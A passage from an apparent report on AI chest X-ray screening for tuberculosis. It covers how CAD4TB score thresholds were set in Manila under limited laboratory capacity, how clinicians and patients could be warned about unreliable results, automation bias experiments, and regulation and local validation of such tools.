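| 25 (first two weeks) | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 28 (nearly eight months) | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| 32 (July to October 2023) | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2 |

The laboratory's limit explains the first increase but not the second, because referrals at a threshold of 28 were already below the limit. The team raised the threshold again after finding that only 1.5% of people who scored 28 to 31 tested positive, compared with 3.5% of those who scored 32 to 35. It estimated that a threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases. That is about one missed case for every 57 tests saved, or 1.7%, which is close to the Ugandan researchers' 2%, although the team did not use the cost rule.

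The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%) and saved 1,579 tests, a far worse trade-off at one missed case for every 18 tests saved. Borrowed and default thresholds have also failed elsewhere, including in people with advanced HIV disease.

The higher threshold probably caused only a small part of the fall in yield from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. Losing seven cases in 340 would have lowered the yield by only about 0.1 percentage points. The project screened different people in the two periods, and chance alone could almost account for the difference.

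The study also cannot show how many cases the project missed. Staff took sputum from people below the threshold only if they had symptoms or a radiologist disagreed with the software, and in a 2016 national survey 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32, but these count only cases that testing found. The higher threshold cannot explain the increase, because raising a threshold cannot increase sensitivity in the same group of people. In Qin and colleagues' South African sample, the same version of CAD4TB gave a quarter of people with tuberculosis a score below 27. If Tondo's patients were similar, the project missed many more than seven cases.

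Matching the radiologists' referral rate also had a weakness, because two readers can each refer 35% of people but choose different people, so their sensitivity can differ. The team chose this method mainly because they expected a familiar workload to make the software easier for staff to accept.

### When the laboratory sets the threshold

Suppose a laboratory can test 350 of the 1,000 people a programme screens. At 10% prevalence, the hypothetical tool flags 360 people, and the laboratory can test nearly all of them. At 50% prevalence, the programme would test all 1,000 under the 2% rule. But the laboratory can still test only 350, and the tool now flags 600, so the programme has to raise its threshold. Even if the software ranked everyone perfectly, at least 150 of the 500 people with tuberculosis would go untested.

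Fixed laboratory capacity therefore raises thresholds in places where the cost rule would lower them. Something similar may be happening in West Nile, a region of Uganda with a lot of tuberculosis. The national threshold for CAD4TB is 50, and a 2024 campaign there tried 30. *CAD4TB’s precision play* (Ocen, 2025) proposes 45 for the region to make screening more efficient.

A programme manager could reply that a lower threshold finds no more cases if the laboratory can't run the extra tests. The added samples would also delay everyone's results. Staff in Tondo told Carnimeo and colleagues that many residents move often, some for work at the port, so a patient may be gone by the time a late result arrives. The district had only four laboratory technicians for ten health centres. If enough patients left before their results came, a lower threshold could mean fewer people treated. The evidence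 for this comes from interviews, and the study did not measure how many patients the project lost through delays.

Staff also argued that any screening method misses some people, and that those who are ill will come back when their symptoms persist. This argument is less convincing, because people without symptoms have no such reason to return and may infect others in the meantime.

The manager's first argument is compatible with the cost rule if F includes everything a needless test uses up. When the laboratory is full, testing one person means not testing another, so a false alarm takes away the chance of finding tuberculosis in the person who goes untested. This raises F, and with it the cut-off, until the number of tests matches the laboratory's capacity. The best use of a fixed number of tests is then to test the people most likely to have the disease.

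But a program can add testing capacity. The Tondo project twice bought another Xpert machine and hired another technician. A program can estimate the value of more capacity from the share of tests just above the threshold that are positive. At the toolkit's price of $13 a test, each case that Tondo missed by raising its threshold from 28 to 32 would have cost about $750 in tests to find. A health ministry that considers this cheap should pay for more tests instead of accepting the higher threshold.

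Pooling can also stretch a laboratory's supply of tests. A technician mixes sputum from several people, runs one test, and retests them individually only if the mixture is positive. WHO now recommends this for places with exceptionally few resources. It works best among people who are unlikely to be ill, so it suits those with scores near the threshold. In pools of four, the people behind the 402 tests that Tondo saved could have been checked with about 125 tests, assuming that mixing the samples hid no cases. The project could then have found the seven extra cases using about 18 tests for each.

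A programme will have to revisit whatever threshold it chooses. WHO advises programmes to keep tracking the share of X-rays that the software flags and how often laboratory tests confirm the disease. Nguyen and colleagues add that programmes should check the threshold again after a substantial software update, and experts advised the Tondo team that version 7 of CAD4TB would need a lower threshold than version 6. Training slides from the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, list four ways to manage a threshold: set it once and leave it, adjust it when problems appear, recalibrate it repeatedly, or carry out the full WHO study. Tondo's repeated adjustments kept the laboratory running, but only tests on a random sample of people with low scores could have measured how many cases the project was missing.

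## How should clinicians be told that an output may be unreliable?

A cut-off determines who gets a sputum test, but a clinician still has to decide what the result means for a particular patient. The clinician may not know how common the disease is at the clinic, whether the software works well in similar patients, or whether anyone has checked it locally. With only a general label such as "interpret with caution", they would not know which of these problems applies or what to do about it.

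| What the clinician needs to know | Workable form | What the clinic needs in order to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| This result means something different here (prevalence) | The local PPV or NPV beside each result | Confirmed diagnoses, including for a sample of unflagged patients |
| This patient is unlike those the tool learned from (case mix) | A note on that patient's result, or no result at all | Facts such as age, CD4 count and past tuberculosis |
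| Nobody has checked the tool here (no local validation) | A notice on every report from the site | A record of the software version, the X-ray machine and the last local study |

A flagged result could include the line "Of every 100 people flagged at this clinic, 25 have tuberculosis", with the date of the figures, because prevalence changes. Whether to withhold a result depends on how informative the score still is. WHO's recommendation does not cover children under 15, so a clinic could block their scores. A score is still informative for an adult with old lung scars, so a note about false alarms would be more useful than no score. The clinic should remove the site notice once it finishes a local study, and restore it after a major software update or a change of X-ray machine. The automated shift detectors described earlier could also trigger its return.

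### Doctors' estimates after a test

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about half of them doctors still in training. The practitioners read short case descriptions and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median answers, followed in brackets by the range that the evidence supports.

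| | Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | Breast cancer (mammogram) | Poor blood supply to the heart (exercise test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% (25–42%) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 10% (1–4.4%) |
| After a positive result | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (3–9%) | 70% (2–11%) |
| After a negative result | 50% (10–19%) | 5% (under 0.05%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |

The practitioners' answers about pneumonia suggest that information about prevalence could help. After a negative X-ray, they lowered their estimated odds of pneumonia by about the right amount, but they had started from a probability of 80%, so their final estimates were far too high, and 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics.

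Telling clinicians the prevalence alone may not be enough, however. Morgan and colleagues also asked about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024), the median answer to a similar question from 414 family physicians in Istanbul was also 95%.

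*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* offers a more charitable explanation for the American results. Doctors may give a higher probability because they are thinking about the harm of missing a disease. This could explain some of the answers about patients, but it fits the arithmetic question less well. The median answer there was exactly the test's specificity, so many respondents probably mistook the specificity for the probability they were asked to give.

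A message that gives doctors the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity and leaves them to combine the three will probably fail. The clinic should do the calculation and print the resulting probability of disease. A graph may work better still. Ataç and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' estimates were successful 8% of the time when they received sensitivity and specificity, 34% with likelihood ratios and 73% with a graph.

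### Has anyone tested a prevalence warning?

No trial appears to have tested the warning, for example by randomly assigning clinicians to see an AI result with or without a local positive predictive value. In the closest experiment, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly laypeople, decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical viral infection. The instructions described dengue as "very rare" in Europe.

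Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools, first alone and then after seeing the tool's advice. One tool was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease. About 90% of the other tool's training patients had dengue, and participants did not know this.

Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by 21%. Advice from the dengue-heavy tool raised them by about 58%, although participants had read that dengue was very rare. As they worked through the cases with that tool, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. Yet when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy tool, compared with 55% with the balanced one.

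Everyone received the information about dengue, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Dengue was also not rare among the invented patients, so following the tool was sometimes correct. The instructions described Europe rather than the tool, and a message that connected the two, such as "this tool diagnoses dengue too often here", might have worked better.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

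General warnings have been tested more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether each had more dark cells or more light cells. An AI tool labelled all 60 samples, and it was wrong about all 10 samples of one type.

In the first experiment, 175 students heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the groups' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak because the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half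 of the AI-assisted samples.

In the second experiment, with 198 online volunteers, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. After the researchers switched the AI off, volunteers who had been warned still made fewer errors on these samples than those who had not (14% versus 28%). In the third experiment, however, people who received the warning and the AI's advice made more errors than people who worked without AI.

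These volunteers could check the AI by looking at the sample again, but a doctor can't tell from a second look at an X-ray how common tuberculosis is at the clinic, or find disease that doesn't show on the image. A reminder that AI can be wrong therefore seems less likely to help with errors related to prevalence or HIV than with misread images.

Clinicians follow wrong advice too. In a pilot study of lung cancer detection, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read eight cancer-free X-rays that the AI had labelled abnormal. Their false-positive rate rose from 51% without AI to as high as 86% with it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40% when it was wrong.

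Showing clinicians performance figures could make them distrust good advice. In a strep throat experiment described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, average trust was 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule and 4.65 for an AI tool shown with its performance figures. The AI was always right, so the experiment could not test whether the figures helped anyone reject bad advice.

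There is even less evidence for telling clinicians that nobody has checked a tool locally. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians did not learn whether the AI they used had been validated, and the researchers suspect that most assumed it had. If doctors generally assume this, a notice would at least correct a false belief, but nobody has measured whether it would change what they do.

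### What happens when the software withholds a result

A radiologist complains in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Researchers have usually assumed that a doctor who receives no prediction will decide as if the AI did not exist.

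In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician did this for three patients without AI and then for six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

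The table covers only the predictions that the software would withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Every clinician in that group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could mean the disease was present or absent, but some may still have read it as a sign that the disease was absent. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the condition with no prediction.

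Among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI. Among those who had, it was only 2 points higher, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. The researchers also knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system can do.

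For tuberculosis, staff may treat a missing score like a low one and send the patient home. A clinic that withholds a score should replace it with an instruction, such as "No score for this patient. Collect sputum." Jabbour and colleagues did not test such an instruction, but it would be harder to misread than "the model defers to you".

### Alerts that clinicians stop reading

Staff can easily miss even good advice, as Penda Health found in Nairobi. The first version of its AI assistant gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and in many cases did not act on correct and useful advice.

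The next version checked every visit automatically. Clinicians could leave a yellow alert for later, but they had to acknowledge a red one before they could continue. In early tests, missing details in a patient's history triggered red alerts too often. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics worked. Closing an alert also triggered a new check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which caused a chain of pop-ups. Penda raised the threshold for red alerts and fixed the pop-up fault.

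Penda also trained and encouraged its staff. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors reported earlier applies to the period after this effort began, compared with 6% in the introductory period. The confidence intervals overlap, and Penda was still adjusting the tool during the introductory period, so encouragement may not explain the whole difference.

Clinicians could also dismiss a warning about prevalence or HIV if it interrupted every visit. It makes more sense to print the local PPV or NPV beside the score and keep compulsory pop-ups for patients who need a different action. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, while in others clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. Showing fewer warnings may make clinicians less likely to dismiss them, but it will not stop clinicians from trusting a wrong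 score.

### What staff and patients in Manila understood

Between January and April 2023, researchers interviewed staff and patients at the screening project in Tondo, Manila, whose threshold changes the previous section described. The project had been using CAD4TB for about three months. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 interviews, three group discussions and four hours of observation.

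Staff had learned when not to trust the software. They had noticed that older people with past tuberculosis or other lung disease often scored in the 40s and 50s without having active tuberculosis. They also knew that the software could mistake nipple shadows for disease, give a falsely high score when a patient had not breathed in fully, and miss the swollen lymph nodes typical of tuberculosis in children. One said that the project would need a new threshold if it switched to a different model of X-ray machine. Notes on individual results could include these details for new staff.

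The display caused confusion. CAD4TB gives a score and a heat map, which colours the suspicious parts of the X-ray. Two X-rays with scores of 94 and 95 had very different heat maps, and some X-rays with low scores had large coloured areas. Trainers had to stress that staff should use the score, not the map, to decide who gets a test. Adding another number or colour to this screen could cause more confusion unless staff learn what it means.

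Some staff wanted the power to overrule the software and test people who scored below the threshold, although they knew this would use up tests. Radiologists faced the reverse problem when the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to them. One admitted to ticking the software's finding on the report form without agreeing with it. This is bad for the patient's record and would spoil any later study that used radiologists' reports to judge the software. A form with a box for "I disagree with the software" would prevent this and help the project see where to look for errors.

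The patients' misunderstandings were more worrying. Some thought that a score below the threshold meant they were free of disease, and one man believed that the computer could "detect all your diseases". A woman was puzzled that her X-ray was negative but her sputum test was positive. People with low scores and no symptoms went to the registration desk on their way out, and no radiologist looked at their X-rays. A warning about negative results that appeared only on a doctor's screen would not have reached them, so the person at the desk needs the warning too, and patients need it in plain words.

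The interviews come from one project, run by a well-resourced charity, and many describe its early months. They show what can go wrong but not how often.

### A message for a negative reading

For the HIV clinic in Maputo, where the software missed half the cases, a message might read as follows.

> **This score is below the cut-off, but that does NOT rule out TB.** At this clinic, 34 of every 100 patients with a score below the cut-off were diagnosed with TB (58 of 170, October 2023 to September 2024). **Today**, collect sputum for Xpert and do a urine LAM test. If the patient cannot produce sputum, still do the urine test. If both tests are negative and the patient is still unwell, ask a doctor to review them for TB.

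The patient could receive a shorter version: "This X-ray check looks only for TB, and it can miss TB in people with HIV. You still need the other tests."

The wording gives staff a count, so they don't have to calculate anything, and includes the next step. The figure of 34 is uncertain because most of the diagnoses were not confirmed by a laboratory. If only confirmed cases counted, it would be about 6 in 100. That is still well above the 2% chance at which the Ugandan researchers would order a test, so the instruction would be the same.

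This message would have appeared on 170 of the clinic's 238 software readings (71%), and staff would soon have stopped reading it. When nearly every negative result needs the same follow-up, the clinic should make the sputum and urine tests routine, whatever the score. New staff can then learn the rule from the message, and patients get the tests even if nobody reads it. Warnings are more useful where only a few patients need different treatment, such as those with advanced HIV disease at a general clinic.

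### What makers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed requirements. Makers of high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software, will have to supply instructions that state the software's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and the software's performance in specific groups of patients. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind the makers of TB X-ray software. The Act as adopted applies them to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay.

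The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Vicente and Matute object that current legislation does not define adequate oversight or the skills overseers need. Their experiments and those of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that human oversight is a weak safeguard if the overseer cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

In the United States, nonbinding draft guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025 recommends that labels describe an AI device's training data, performance and limitations. A separate federal rule on health-record systems, which took effect the same month, went further by requiring suppliers of these systems to let users see which patients each predictive tool they provided was for, what data it was trained on and, where available, how well it worked on local data. The rule did not cover X-ray software that a hospital buys separately. In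 December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

WHO guidance does not bind makers either. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it emphasises that the software's intended use, target population and place in a country's screening system should be explicit.

Countries where tuberculosis is common may control a tool through health authorities as well as device law. In Kenya, the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee all approved Penda's study. The study excluded one Penda clinic because it was in a neighbouring county that the application did not cover. These approvals were for research and did not oblige a maker to tell every buyer about its training patients. National tuberculosis programmes can also decide how a tool is used, as Mozambique's did when it adopted the maker's default threshold.

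Better disclosure would help a hospital judge whether its patients resemble the training patients, but it would not give the hospital its own positive predictive value, which no maker can know in advance.

### One approval or repeated local checks?

A single central evaluation lets experts run every product on the same X-rays and spares each clinic the work. FIND, a non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests, runs such a platform with X-rays mostly from low- and middle-income countries. Nguyen and colleagues note that it can compare products fairly and report results separately for important groups of patients. Many small clinics could not do this themselves because they do not see enough people with confirmed tuberculosis in a year.

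A good product can pass a central evaluation and still fail because of a bad threshold, as CAD4TB would have in South Africa with the threshold from Dhaka. Nguyen and colleagues say that independent benchmarking does not replace local verification. WHO recommends short studies among the people a programme routinely screens, to confirm that the threshold catches enough cases and to count the confirmatory tests it will require. In allAfrica, Naidoo likewise argues for testing each tool with data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, then auditing it regularly.

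It is difficult to decide what counts as "local", and a small study may by chance replace a reasonable threshold with a worse one. This risk is a good argument against asking every clinic to run its own study, but a weaker one against a regional study of clinics with similar patients and equipment.

WHO's full threshold study is most expensive where tuberculosis is rare. The programme usually has to fund local checks, and in Tondo a medical charity did the work. Makers decide when to release a new version, and each release can oblige their customers to check the threshold again. Nguyen and colleagues advise programmes to budget for updates, training and data management as well as the licence, but they do not say who should pay for validation.

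It would be fairer for makers to pay for the checks that their updates make necessary. A health ministry could keep a collection of local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and its purchase contract could require the maker to fund a test of each new version on them before clinics switch. Checking against stored X-rays would need no new sputum tests, but it would not detect a change in the patients, so programmes would still have to test a random sample of unflagged people from time to time. Those results would also supply the local figures for the message beside each score.
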